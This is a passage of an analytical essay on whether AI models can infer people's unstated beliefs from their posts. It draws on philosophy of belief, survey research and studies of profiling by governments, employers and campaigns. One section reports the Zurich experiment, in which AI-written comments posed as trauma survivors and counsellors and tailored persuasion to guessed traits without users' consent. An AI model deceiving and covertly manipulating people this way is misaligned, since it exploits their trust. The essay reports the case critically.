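Gordon and Van Durme suggest looking for general knowledge in presuppositions, since "Both my legs hurt" shows that the speaker takes people to have two legs. They also look for signs that something was unexpected. In "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break", the "but" shows that dropped glasses usually break. Similarly, if Ruth had written that the bus lane delays her *but* she supports it, she would have shown that she expects delayed drivers to oppose it.

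Most presuppositions are too widely shared to reveal much about the author. The informative ones are disputed. Ruth's question "When will the council stop punishing families?" presupposes that the council punishes families, which many of her neighbours would deny.

This inference fails if Ruth doesn't believe what her sentence presupposes. The Stanford Encyclopedia distinguishes believing a claim from accepting it. For example, a scientist may work with a theory without thinking it literally true. Ruth could accept another commenter's account of the library's history without believing it, to keep the discussion focused on Sundays. She might also be imitating the way the other side talks.

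Ruth seems to offer her second sentence as an explanation of the first, but it works as one only with a premise she doesn't state. She may believe that people without school-age children don't realise how many families use the library on Sundays. Or she may think that councillors do realise this and vote in their own interests. Her comment fits both the view that the council is ignorant of families' needs and the view that it is selfish.

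A reader who wants to be fair to Ruth will tend to supply the most sensible premise, which may be better than the one she had in mind. She may not have had one. If someone challenged her, she might come up with a premise on the spot and sincerely say it was what she had meant, just as Anna came up with an opinion about nuclear power. The second sentence may also be only an insult.

In 2018, Ivan Habernal and colleagues published a test that gives a program a claim, a reason and two possible missing premises. The program has to choose the premise that makes the reason support the claim. In one item, the claim is that Google isn't a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The correct premise is that other search engines don't redirect to Google.

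A year later, Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao found that BERT, an early language model, chose correctly up to 77% of the time, three points below untrained people. But it was relying on clues such as the word "not", which appeared more often in the correct premises. They added a copy of each item with the claim reversed, so that the other premise became the correct one and these clues no longer helped. BERT's best score then fell to about 53%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

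BERT is far weaker than today's models, so its score is little evidence of how well they would do. But a better score wouldn't solve the problem with Ruth's comment, because the test only checks whether a model can pick the premise that would complete an argument, which may not be the one the author believed.

A model could predict a person's unstated belief from a stated one if the two usually go together. For example, people who want the library open on Sundays may be more likely than average to want higher council spending. If Ruth writes that she wants the library open on Sundays, a model could predict that she also wants higher spending. This could be wrong, because she might want the council to pay for the library by closing the swimming pool. The prediction uses only her position on the library, so it is the same for everyone who shares that position.

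Errors compound when each guess depends on the one before. Suppose a reader has a 90% chance of being right that Ruth opposes the closure. If that guess is right, there is a 60% chance that the reader has also found the right premise, and if that is right too, a 70% chance of guessing her view on spending correctly. The chance that all three are right is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7, or about 38%. A fluent paragraph about Ruth's "view of local government" could easily include all three guesses without showing which of them her comment supports.

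### Skills and motives that people can't describe

Ruth could state many of her tacit beliefs if someone asked the right question, but she may know other things that she can't put into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi argued in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that people know more than they can tell. For example, they can recognise a familiar face among thousands but usually can't say how.

It isn't clear that knowing how to do something consists of having beliefs. Drayson, in *The fragmented mind*, discusses a pianist who can play "Moon River" but can't describe what she knows. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson hold that she knows a fact about how to play it. Stanley adds that she may be able to express this fact by saying "this is the way to play it" as she demonstrates. Jerry Fodor instead attributed the instructions for playing it to parts of her mind's information-processing system,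 so on his account she needn't believe them herself.

A reader may notice a pattern in someone's comments that the writer has never noticed, and it can be unclear whether the pattern reflects a belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a chess program that almost always tries to bring its queen out early because of how its rules combine, though no rule tells it to. Suppose Ruth always sides with tenants against landlords and with corner shops against supermarkets. A model might conclude that she believes the weaker side is usually right. That conclusion could predict her next comment very well, but Ruth might reject it because she thinks she judged each dispute on its details.

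If having a belief means fitting a pattern of behaviour, as Dennett thought, the model may have inferred a real belief that Ruth doesn't recognise as hers. But if a belief has to be stored in her mind, the model may have predicted correctly by attributing to her a belief she doesn't have. More comments that fit the pattern wouldn't settle which description is right.

People can also be wrong about their motives. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) describes an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None of them mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when asked, nearly all denied that it had influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their own behaviour by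 picking a plausible cause, much as an outsider would.

If they are right, the reasons Ruth gives for supporting the bus lane are less trustworthy than her statement that she supports it. She might sincerely write that the lane will reduce pollution, even if her brother's job influenced her more. A model that identified pollution as her motive would then be wrong, although its output would match her comments and her answers in an interview.

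The shoppers may really have believed that the pair they chose was better made, and been wrong only about where that belief came from. So the experiment doesn't show that people are generally ignorant of what they believe.

### Do implicit attitude tests measure beliefs?

Psychologists have developed tests that don't rely on people describing their own attitudes. In one type, participants sort words and faces as quickly as they can. A white participant may respond faster when pairing negative words with dark-skinned faces and positive words with light-skinned faces than when the pairings are reversed. The same person may sincerely say that all races are equal.

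Researchers disagree about whether this result reveals a belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, it may show only an association the participant picked up from the surrounding culture. Someone who has watched hundreds of films with foreign villains might connect foreign accents with crime and still think the connection is nonsense.

The philosopher Tamar Gendler proposes a separate category, "alief", for automatic reactions that don't respond to evidence as beliefs do. Her best-known example is a visitor who trembles on the glass walkway at the Grand Canyon while believing it is perfectly safe.

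Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think the conflicting reactions can come from real beliefs stored in separate parts of the mind. On their account, a person may use egalitarian beliefs when speaking and planning, while racist beliefs affect quicker behaviour, such as crossing the street to avoid someone. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel treats believing something as having many tendencies in what one says, does and feels, so someone with only some of them is in between believing and not believing. Marley-Payne, in *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*, criticises a third position, intellectualism, which holds that people whose speech and behaviour conflict believe what they say.

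People who hold these theories would judge the same profile differently. Suppose a man posts that all races are equal, and means it, but shows a racial bias on a sorting test. If a model's profile of him includes this stated belief, an intellectualist would call the profile correct. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum could call it correct but incomplete, and Schwitzgebel might call it only partly true. They could agree on everything the man says and does, so testing him again wouldn't resolve the disagreement.

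A model could infer someone's unstated beliefs from the topics they tend to mention together in their posts. If Ruth mentions teenagers mostly in comments about litter and broken windows, the model might infer that she thinks teenagers are troublemakers. But she would have had little reason to write about teenagers who walked home quietly, so reporting bias could produce the same comments even if she thinks most teenagers behave well.

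## Opinions that are unsettled or contradictory

Suppose Ruth says in a survey that the council should spend more, then says six months later that it should spend less. She may have changed her mind, misread one of the questions, or never had a settled opinion. Political scientists have argued since the 1960s about which of these explains most changes in people's answers. If people often have no settled opinion, even someone who interprets their posts perfectly can't reliably predict what they will say next.

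### The same questions, years apart

Between 1956 and 1960, American researchers asked the same people the same policy questions up to three times, about two years apart. Converse (1964) reported in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* that, on a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews. Chance alone would have produced 10 in 20. From votes in Congress, Converse estimated that about 18 in 20 members would have stayed on the same side. Ordinary people's party loyalties were also far more stable than their views on policy.

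People's first and second answers predicted their third answers equally well. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the second answers should have been the better predictor. Converse therefore tried a simple model in which some people have a fixed opinion and everyone else answers at random. It fitted almost perfectly for a question about whether government or private business should provide things like housing and electrical power, which few people had much reason to think about. He estimated that fewer than 20% of the electorate had a real opinion on it. The model fitted other questions somewhat less well, which Converse attributed to a small number of people who had really changed their minds. He concluded that large parts of the public "do not have meaningful beliefs", even on issues that politicians had fought over for years.

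In this model, people who answer at random can look as if they have an opinion. Half of them will take the same side twice by chance, so if 13 in 20 people give matching answers, 30% have fixed opinions and 70% answer at random (0.30 + 0.70/2 = 0.65). After three interviews, a quarter of the random group, or 17.5% of everyone, will have taken the same side every time. They make up more than a third of the people who look consistent.

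Converse also considered whether people with little interest in politics might combine opinions in ways that make sense to them but not to researchers. He rejected this because such people should give the same answers each time they are asked, but they often did not.

### Are the questions to blame?

Ruth might change her answer even if her opinion stayed the same. Suppose a survey offers "spend more", "spend about the same" and "spend less", and she wants a 2% increase. She could reasonably choose "more" one year and "about the same" the next. Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, estimated how much of the inconsistency in people's answers comes from vague questions and answer options. By his estimates, this vagueness accounted for nearly all of the inconsistency in the main earlier study.

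Converse had anticipated the objection. He found that people who had brought up a subject unprompted during their interviews gave much more stable answers about it, almost as stable as their party loyalties. The same questions therefore worked well for people who cared about the subject.

If vague questions add random error to each answer, averaging several answers on the same subject should cancel out much of it. Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder used this method in *The Strength of Issues* (2008) and found that most people had stable opinions, at least on broad areas such as the economy.

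But averaging reduces every kind of randomness, as Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2019) point out in *The Importance of Knowing "What Goes with What"*. If Ruth is torn about spending and picks each answer on impulse, averaging will smooth out that variation too. A more stable average therefore doesn't show that the questions were at fault.

Freeder and colleagues looked instead at who gave stable answers. One of their surveys asked Americans in 1972 and again in 1976 about four economic policies and where the presidential candidates stood on each. The researchers gave people credit for a policy if they placed the more liberal candidate to the left of the more conservative one in both years. The table shows how closely people's average positions in the two years correlated.

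| Policies on which the person placed the candidates correctly | Correlation, 1972 to 1976 | Share of people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.36 | 35% |
| 1 | 0.55 | 25% |
| 2 | 0.54 | 13% |
| 3 | 0.79 | 20% |
| 4 | 0.88 | 8% |

Everyone answered the same questions, so vague wording can't easily explain why some people were so much more stable. Attentive people might understand the questions better, but the same person was also more likely to stay on one side of an issue if they knew where the parties or candidates stood on it. Freeder and colleagues leave open whether this knowledge causes the stability, since someone may learn the parties' positions because they care about the issue.

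Even people who knew where the parties stood gave unstable answers on most issues if they disagreed with their own party. Freeder and colleagues estimate that only 20% to 40% of Americans hold stable views on many policy issues. Opinions on a few subjects, such as abortion, were fairly stable even among people who didn't know the parties' positions.

Other research suggests that opinions are more stable. *Static stability and evolving constraint* analyses surveys from the 1970s, 1990s and 2010s and finds surprisingly stable preferences in all three periods, among people of high and low political sophistication alike. A study that Michigan State University describes in *Attitude stability* found that people who identified with an ideology had more stable positions, while political interest and education made no significant difference.

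Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an opinion. A person's general leaning on the economy can be stable even when their answers about particular policies are not. General leanings are also more stable among people who know more about politics. When Freeder and colleagues averaged people's answers to 25 economic questions, the correlation over four years was 0.86 for the fifth who knew most about politics and 0.52 for the fifth who knew least.

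Ruth's view of the bus lane is probably more stable than a typical survey answer, because she chose to write about it, much like the people in Converse's check who brought up a subject themselves. This reasoning doesn't apply to nuclear power, which she has never chosen to write about.

### Whichever ideas come to mind

People can give unstable answers without answering at random. Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, propose that most people have conflicting ideas, or "considerations", about most issues. A survey question brings some of these to mind, and the person averages them into an answer. Recent thoughts are somewhat more likely to come up.

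In one study, a teacher strongly favoured more government spending because schools were in crisis. A month later, the same teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and didn't mention schools. Both answers may have been sincere.

Earlier questions can also affect answers by bringing ideas to mind. In a Cold War experiment, 37% of Americans were willing to let communist reporters into the United States. When people were first asked whether Russia should admit American reporters, which most favoured, the figure rose to 73%.

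Zaller and Feldman looked directly for conflicting ideas in a 1987 survey whose participants were interviewed twice, a month apart, about job guarantees, government services and aid to black Americans. Some participants answered each question and then said what had gone through their minds. Between 36% and 48% of them, depending on the issue, showed signs of being torn. Others talked about the issue before answering, and about 75% of them showed signs of being torn.

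The ideas people mentioned also tended to match their answers. Within a single interview, the correlations were about 0.7 to 0.8 when people explained their answers afterwards, and 0.3 to 0.6 when they discussed their ideas before answering. Zaller and Feldman think coding errors caused much of the difference. But people may also have been justifying answers they had already given, as the shoppers did when they explained their choice of stockings. The lower correlations are therefore better evidence that these ideas shape the answers.

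People who change their answer to a question usually don't switch sides. In a 1980 survey that Zaller and Feldman reanalysed, only about half of the participants gave the same answer six months later on relations with Russia or on government services, but most of the changes involved the middle position or "unsure". Among people who took a side both times, 76% stayed on the same side about Russia and 80% about services.

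### The most a profile could get right

Suppose the ideas that come to Ruth's mind lead her to say yes to more council spending on 60% of occasions and no on the other 40%. If she answers on two unrelated occasions, the chance that her answers match is

$$0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.52$$

If a person's answer to a question depends on what is on her mind, and she says yes 60% of the time, a perfect profile of her should predict yes and will be right 60% of the time. Reading more of her comments can't raise that figure, because they don't show what will be on her mind when she answers.

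Dividing 0.60 by 0.52 gives a normalised accuracy of 1.15, again above 1. On a yes-or-no question, the score can reach about 1.21 when a person gives the same answer 71% of the time.

How far above 1 a model could score depends on why people's answers vary. Converse's figure of 13 in 20 would result if 30% of the public had fixed opinions and the rest answered at random. It would also result if half the public leaned towards yes, half leaned towards no, and everyone gave their usual answer about 77% of the time.

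| | 30% fixed, 70% random | Everyone leans one way |
|---|---|---|
| Same side in two interviews | 65% | 65% |
| Same side in three interviews | 47.5% | 47.5% |
| Same side in four interviews | 39% | 36% |
| Best possible accuracy for one answer | 65% | 77% |

Interviewing people three times can't show whether each person leans towards one answer or most people answer at random, and even four interviews would need a large sample. But a perfect model would be right 77% of the time in the first case, for a normalised accuracy of 1.19, and no more than 65% of the time in the second, for a normalised accuracy of 1.

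Someone who says yes 77% of the time may have a settled opinion that the survey measures badly, as Achen argues, or may be torn, as Zaller and Feldman argue. If the opinion is settled, a profile should simply state it. If the person is torn, the profile should give the ideas on both sides and say which side the person usually takes.

A model could beat Ruth's 60% limit if it knew the circumstances in which she was asked. Suppose that on a third of the days when someone might ask her, she has just read about waste at the council. She says yes 20% of the time on those days and 80% of the time on the others, which averages 60%. A model that knew whether she had read about the waste could predict no when she had and yes when she hadn't, and would be right 80% of the time.

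Models may overreact to such information, though. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (Proma, Druckman and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models the demographics and personality scores of 341 people, then asked for each person's view of statements about immigration or oil and fuel. The best model's first answers correlated with the people's at 0.31. Each model then saw the same opinions from other participants that the real person had seen. Among people, changes in opinion correlated at about 0.32 with the gap between their first answer and the others' average. The correlation was higher for 11 of the 12 models, reaching 0.55. Researchers can run all 12 models on their own computers, so leading commercial ones may behave differently. Still, a model told that Ruth had just read about waste might overestimate how much her opinion changed.

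### Half-believing, and believing both

Suppose Ruth comments under an article about tax that the council wastes a fortune, and under an article about the library that it has nothing left to cut. She is sure of herself both times. Does she believe that the council wastes money?

Schwitzgebel, who treats a belief as a set of tendencies, thinks such questions may have no yes-or-no answer. In *How in between cases of belief differ* (2015), he calls the typical pattern for a belief its "dispositional stereotype". Someone who believes the council wastes money would typically complain about its spending, expect an audit to find problems and doubt its claims to be short of money. Ruth fits some of this pattern. In *In Between* (2001), Schwitzgebel argues that people often fit such patterns only partly. One of his cases is a person who gradually loses the ability to recall somebody's name over a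 lifetime, where there need not be a particular day on which the person stops knowing it.

On this view, a correct profile would record that Ruth tends to complain of waste when the subject is tax and to defend the council when the subject is services. Adding either "yes" or "no" for "believes the council wastes money" would make the profile less accurate.

Critics reply that degrees of belief could handle these cases, so a profile might say that Ruth is 60% confident. That figure might predict how often she complains of waste, but it misdescribes her state of mind in each comment. Someone who is 60% confident should hedge, or at least accept only bets that make sense at those odds, whereas Ruth is certain both times.

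Philosophers also disagree about people like the man who sincerely posts that all races are equal but shows a racial bias on a sorting test. *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* discusses a similar case, Juliet. According to Schwitzgebel, Rowbottom thinks she alternates between believing in equality and not believing in it, while Zimmerman thinks she believes in it throughout. If Rowbottom's account also fits Ruth, her profile should give a date or an occasion for each belief. If Zimmerman is right about Juliet, her profile should list the belief in equality and describe her contrary behaviour separately.

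Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's account of separately stored beliefs is one version of a wider idea that a mind contains fragments, which are sets of beliefs that people use in different settings. Sara Aronowitz (2023), reviewing a collection of essays on the idea, gives the example of someone who knows in a biology discussion that sea cucumbers are animals related to starfish, but may not use that knowledge when reading a menu. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* credits the idea to Robert Stalnaker and describes how Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo developed it. In their version, people can access different information under different conditions. This could also fit Schwitzgebel's example of Ben, who has read an email saying that a bridge on his route is closed, but keeps driving to it and remembers the email only when he sees the bridge.

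On this view, Ruth fully believes both things, each in its own setting. Her profile should have two entries:

- when thinking about tax: the council wastes money
- when thinking about services: the council has nothing left to cut

This profile predicts that Ruth will complain of waste if the newspaper runs an article about a tax rise, and anyone can check whether she does. A program that averages her comments would lose this information and make her look neutral.

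Schwarz, in *Reasoning III (Fragmentation)*, argues that beliefs are fragmented only if the division shows up in behaviour, so that the best explanation of someone's actions involves a belief in some contexts but not in others. Storing beliefs in different parts of the brain isn't enough. Norby, in *Against fragmentation*, objects that the word "fragment" doesn't refer to anything psychological in the cases where philosophers usually use it. The objection is strongest when someone adds fragments after the fact. If Ruth's profile needs a new fragment for each comment that doesn't fit, it only repeats what she wrote. But two fragments that correctly predict her next twenty comments are useful to a profiler even if Norby is right about her mind.

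Converse describes an experiment in which McGuire scattered the parts of several logical arguments through a long questionnaire for students, without mentioning that they were connected. When the students answered again a week later, their answers were significantly more consistent. Bringing related beliefs to mind within a short time seems to have been enough to make some students adjust them. An interviewer who asks Ruth about tax and the library in one sitting might therefore find her beliefs more consistent than her comments suggest, partly because the interview prompted her to adjust them.

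Comments may show a person's opinions in only one setting. If Ruth commented only on articles about tax, a reader would have no reason to suspect that she also believes there is nothing left to cut.

### Profiles that are too consistent

Converse used the word "constraint" to mean how well you can predict a person's other opinions from one of them. Constraint doesn't have to come from logic. The Shakers, an American religious community, dressed plainly, practised celibacy and kept apart from the wider world. They also prized labour-saving inventions and built a forerunner of the washing machine, though someone familiar with the Amish would expect them to distrust machines.

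Converse argued that a small number of people combine opinions into packages, and everyone else learns from them which opinions go together. People who follow politics less learn less of the package. In his data, people who wanted more government welfare services were also more insistent on cutting taxes. A government could do both by borrowing or cutting other spending, but someone who expected voters to think like politicians would not predict the combination. Opinions may have become more closely linked since then, but according to Coppock and Green (2022), ordinary voters' opinions on different policy areas are still only weakly correlated.

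Language models learn from text in which these packages of opinions are common, and they may attribute the whole package to people who hold only part of it. In *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, Barrie and Cerina (2026) gave 28 models demographic descriptions of people and had them answer 52 questions about attitudes. They compared the links between the models' answers with the links between people's answers in the 2024 General Social Survey.

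One measure of constraint is the share of the variation in answers that a single underlying dimension, such as left to right, can explain. For two questions whose answers correlate at r, this share is (1 + r)/2, so it is 60% if r is 0.2 and 90% if r is 0.8. Another measure summarises how strongly all the answers depend on one another.

The models' opinions were substantially more constrained than people's, meaning that one opinion more strongly predicted another. Accounting for demographics reduced this constraint much more for the models than for people, so the links between the models' opinions depended more on demographics. The models' answers also exaggerated the main dimension of opinion and missed smaller patterns, such as those that might distinguish people who are left-wing on welfare but conservative on crime.

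A model could produce this result even if everything it had learned about groups were accurate. Suppose 70% of left-wing people and 30% of right-wing people favour rent control, and the same percentages favour a carbon tax. Suppose the two sides are equally large, and the two opinions are unrelated within each side. Across the whole population, the opinions then correlate at only 0.16. A model that always picks the likelier answer will assign both opinions to every left-wing person and neither to any right-wing person, so they correlate at 1 in its answers. Each guess is right 70% of the time, which is the best anyone could do knowing only a person's side, but only 49% of people hold the pair of opinions that the model assigns them.

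Profiles built from posts contain more than demographics, so Barrie and Cerina's result may not fully apply to them. *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* is a closer comparison, because its models received real people's political leanings, trust in science and media habits as well as their demographics. The table shows the correlation between believing false claims and being willing to share them.

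| Survey | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Public health, United States | 0.61 | 0.90 to 0.93 |
| Climate change, United States | 0.42 | 0.95 to 0.96 |
| Pandemic politics, South Korea | 0.34 | 0.74 to 0.77 |

The profiles explained 4% to 23% of the variation in people's answers, but 58% to 87% of the variation in the models' answers. People with similar profiles often disagreed, but the models gave similar answers for them.

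These figures probably overstate the problem for any single model. The researchers calculated them from the averaged answers of many models, and averaging strengthens correlations by removing random variation, as it does with survey questions. They also told the models to answer only from the profile and never to say "unknown". Still, the opinions of Park and colleagues' simulated people were too consistent with one another even when the model worked from two-hour interviews, so more information doesn't remove the problem.

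In a profile built from comments, the distortion should be smaller for opinions the person has stated than for those the model fills in. If Ruth writes that she wants higher taxes and fewer immigrants, a model can record both without guessing whether they go together, but it has to infer her view of nuclear power. The distortion probably also depends on who is writing. Someone who argues about politics every day is likely to know the usual packages of opinions and hold more of one, so filling in the rest may work fairly well. Ruth writes mostly about parking and the library, and her other opinions may fit together much more loosely.

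Researchers could also measure this distortion by building profiles from the posts of General Social Survey participants and comparing the correlations between opinions in the profiles with those in the survey. Measuring accuracy on each question wouldn't be enough, as the rent control example shows. Researchers would also need to let the model answer "no settled opinion", and to survey people more than once to check when that answer was right.

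## What happens when profiles are used on real people

Governments, employers and campaigns use guesses about people's beliefs to decide whom to investigate, hire or try to persuade. A wrong guess, which in a study only lowers an accuracy score, can then lead to someone being investigated or turned down for a job. The organizations using these guesses rarely publish how often they are right.

### Visa holders and migrants in the United States

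In January 2025, President Trump signed an executive order requiring the government to ensure that foreigners in the country don't bear "hostile attitudes" towards its people, institutions or founding principles. Attitudes are private, so officials enforcing the order have to infer them.

The State Department then expanded its checks of visa applicants' posts in stages. It started with students and exchange visitors and added skilled workers in December 2025. Since October 2026 it has also checked foreign journalists, and it tells the newly added applicants to set their profiles to public (US State Department, *Announcement of Expanded Screening and Vetting for Visa Applicants*, 2026). Visitors from the 42 countries whose citizens don't need a visa can still leave the social media question blank. A plan to make an answer compulsory had not taken effect by 3 December, according to Van der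 Velde's *The ESTA social media requirement is still a proposal* (2026).

A separate agency, USCIS, handles work permits, asylum and citizenship. In April 2025 it announced that it would count antisemitic activity on social media against applicants. It completed 12,502 social media checks in fiscal year 2025, according to the *Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2026), which the US Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York filed in response to a lawsuit. That number doesn't show how many people the agency flagged or refused, or how many of those it misjudged.

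The best record of what happened to individuals comes from a trial in Boston, which led to Judge Young's *Deportation Ruling* (2025). In March 2025, officials told an intelligence office in the Department of Homeland Security to review about 5,000 names. Most of the names came from Canary Mission, a website that lists people it accuses of promoting hatred of the United States, Israel and Jews. Analysts wrote reports on fewer than 5% of the names, and the State Department decided what to do. The analysts looked for support for terrorist organisations, among other things, but nobody had given them a definition of "support".

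One report was about Yunseo Chung, a permanent resident who faced charges including trespass after a protest at Barnard College where people handed out flyers written by Hamas. A letter to the State Department listed the flyers among the reasons for concern, along with posts indicating she was a figure in the protest. Young points out that there was no allegation or evidence that Chung had distributed flyers herself. The officials treated her presence at the protest as a sign of what she believed.

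Young ruled that the government had unlawfully targeted people for pro-Palestinian speech. According to Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Student Deportation Policy Ruled Unconstitutional*, he found that officials had singled out a handful of people. He did not find a policy of deporting everyone with such views. The government has appealed, but in a second case, *Stanford Daily v. Rubio* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), it did not dispute his findings of fact.

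AI's role is less clear. The analysts in the Boston case started from lists of names. Three labour unions allege in a lawsuit that the government uses AI to search the posts of visa holders and permanent residents for views it dislikes (complaint published by the digital rights group EFF, 2026). The government says in its brief that no surveillance technology or screening programme identified the three permanent residents whose cases the lawsuit describes. It calls the alleged programme a mixture of unrelated statements and actions by different agencies, and denies that the evidence shows social media checks on all visa holders. EFF reported that a judge allowed the case to proceed on 1 October 2026, but he has not yet decided whether the allegations are true.

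### Police and protesters

Police mostly seem to have used posts to find out about protests, which is easier than finding out what people believe. In March 2025 The Intercept reported that Dataminr, a company that scans social media for breaking news, had alerted Los Angeles police to the times and places of dozens of protests about Gaza, some before they took place. Going to a protest doesn't show what a person believes, since they may support it, oppose it or be reporting on it.

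Memphis police collected information about individual activists, partly through a fake Facebook account in the name of "Bob Smith". This was ordinary undercover work, in which a person read the posts. In 2018 a federal judge ruled that the department had violated a 1978 agreement not to gather political intelligence.

Automated tools have also targeted people on the right. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Stop the Chill* (2026) describes how a US Postal Service unit tracked posts about protests against lockdowns and 5G on Parler and Telegram in 2021. The Postal Service's inspector general later found that some of the unit's searches exceeded its legal authority. In 2025, Immigration and Customs Enforcement sought contractors to classify the "sentiment" of posts as positive, neutral or negative. The request doesn't show that the agency used such a system, and sentiment isn't the same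 as stance. None of these accounts includes an error rate.

### Job applicants

In 2018 the Washington Post described Predictim, a company that scanned babysitters' posts and scored them from 1 to 5 for risks such as drug abuse, bullying and a "bad attitude". One mother learned that her babysitter scored 2 for bullying and disrespect. The company didn't explain which posts led to the score or publish an error rate, so neither the mother nor the babysitter could tell whether the program had misread a joke. Facebook and Twitter soon restricted the company's access to their data.

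Chad Van Iddekinge and colleagues (2016) had recruiters rate students' Facebook profiles, then compared the ratings with supervisors' later reviews of the students' job performance. The correlations ranged from −0.13 to −0.04, so the ratings did not usefully predict performance. The ratings also tended to favour women and white students.

Employers can also discriminate based on something they read correctly. Alessandro Acquisti and Christina Fong sent applications from invented candidates to more than 4,000 American employers and put details such as the candidate's religion only on social media. The Muslim candidate got 13% fewer callbacks than the Christian one. That difference wasn't statistically significant nationally, but it was in Republican areas.

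### Arguments tailored to a profile

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a subreddit where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. For some comments, one language model first read the poster's history and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation. Another model then wrote a reply tailored to those traits. In some comments, the AI posed as a person such as a rape survivor or a trauma counsellor.

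Forum users mark comments that change their view. In the researchers' draft results, about 18% of the personalised comments earned this mark, compared with 17% of AI comments written without a profile and about 3% of comments by ordinary users. Both kinds of AI comment did much better than ordinary users' comments, but the gap of one percentage point between them is too small to show that the profiles helped. The draft gave no error rate for the guessed traits, so we can't tell whether the profiles were wrong or were accurate but made little difference.

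Moderators of the forum revealed the experiment in April 2025, after the researchers contacted them. The forum's users had not consented to it. After widespread criticism, the university said the researchers would not publish the results.

Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, had made much bolder claims for the same idea. It worked for Ted Cruz's and then Donald Trump's campaign before the 2016 election. It obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users through a personality app that only about 270,000 people had installed. Its personality scores came largely from the pages people had liked, not from their writing.

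Aleksandr Kogan, who built the app, later wrote that the scores were six times as likely to be wrong on all five traits as to be right on all five. Whether that is worse than guessing depends on what he counted as right. If each trait had three levels, random guesses would get all five wrong 32 times as often as they got all five right. The UK's data protection regulator concluded in 2020 that the company had mostly used common methods, and that its own staff had doubts about its marketing. Nobody has shown that its profiles changed the result of an election.

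### Looking for a rare belief

An agency looking for a few dangerous people has a harder problem than a campaign does, because almost everyone it checks is harmless.

Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 commenters hold some extreme view, and a model is right about 80% of the people who hold it and 80% of those who don't. The model flags 800 people who hold the view and 19,800 of the 99,000 who don't, so fewer than 4% of the people it flags hold the view.

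| Accuracy for both groups | Holders flagged | Others flagged | Share of flagged people who hold the view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 800 | 19,800 | 3.9% |
| 95% | 950 | 4,950 | 16.1% |
| 99% | 990 | 990 | 50.0% |
| 99.9% | 999 | 99 | 91.0% |

An accuracy of 80% is already a generous assumption. GPT-4o reached about that level when it guessed the party of committed partisans, and hardly any test in the earlier sections comes near 99%.

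Checking everyone on the list with a second model helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If the two models' errors were unrelated, a second model with 80% accuracy would leave 640 people who hold the view (14% of the remaining list) and 3,960 who don't. In practice, two models reading the same posts may well wrongly flag many of the same people.

Terrorism is far rarer than the view in this example. Government Executive, a magazine for US officials, cites a Cato Institute calculation that one deadly terrorist entered the country for every 379 million approvals from 2002 to 2016. A test that wrongly flagged one in a million harmless approvals would produce about 379 false alarms for each such terrorist. The figure covers only people who had passed existing checks, so the rate among all applicants may have been higher.

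### The case for screening

Defenders of screening can reply that a flag only starts an inquiry. In the example, holders of the belief make up 3.9% of the model's list, compared with 1% of the population. The list could be useful if an officer can clear everyone else on it quickly and fairly. According to the government's brief, a March 2025 cable to consular officers says that posts can open lines of questioning, but officers may not revoke a visa on suspicion alone. They need specific information that meets one of the grounds in the law.

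The State Department argues that every visa decision is a national security decision, that it should use all available information, and that a visa is a privilege. *Doc Society v. Pompeo* (2023) was a failed challenge to an earlier rule requiring applicants to list their social media accounts. The US District Court for the District of Columbia described the rule's aims as confirming who applicants are, checking that they are telling the truth, and judging how likely they are to commit crimes or terrorism.

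The first two aims are easier to defend because they don't require anyone to infer a belief. If a man applies for a tourist visa and posts that he starts work in Texas on Monday, an officer can ask him about the contradiction. An employer who finds that an applicant has threatened a colleague is relying on something the applicant wrote.

Human review is a weaker safeguard for inferred beliefs than for facts such as a date of birth, which an officer can check against a passport. To judge whether someone supports a terrorist group, the officer may have only the same ambiguous posts the profile was based on. Keeping opinions out of one's posts may not help. In a 2025 trial of the screening on visa applicants connected with Harvard, the State Department told officers to consider whether having a private account, or no account, affected an applicant's credibility.

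There is little public evidence of benefits. *Document re*, apparently written by the National Counterterrorism Center for a review under President Biden, concludes that using social media identifiers had "very little impact" on screening. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which has opposed these policies in court, obtained a heavily redacted copy through a lawsuit. The document predates today's language models, and it doesn't show whether the rule discouraged anyone dangerous from applying.

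### Harm from right and wrong profiles

A more accurate model would make fewer false accusations but expose more of the people who do hold the view. In the table, raising accuracy from 80% to 95% saves 14,850 people from a false accusation and exposes another 150 who hold the view. Most people would welcome both changes if the view is support for a bombing, but if it is opposition to a dictator, those 150 people may go to prison as a result.

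A correct profile can also help someone exploit its subject. A fraudster who knows that Ruth is religious and worried about the library could write her a convincing appeal for a fake charity. She wouldn't have to be on any official list, and she might never find out how the fraudster chose her.

A wrong profile of someone's beliefs is hard to rebut. If an agency has the wrong date of birth for Ruth, she can produce her birth certificate, but she has no document to prove that she doesn't secretly admire a terrorist group. She could point to posts in which she condemned the group, but many people won't have written any, since they take it for granted that terrorism is wrong.

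Once a label is in a file, other people may treat it as a fact. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which represents the professors who brought the Boston case, argues in *Trial Evidence Reveals Concerted Effort to Deport Noncitizens for Their Political Speech* that officials' reports repeated unchecked allegations from the website Canary Mission. Judge Young did not decide whether the website's claims were true.

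### Putting a name to an account
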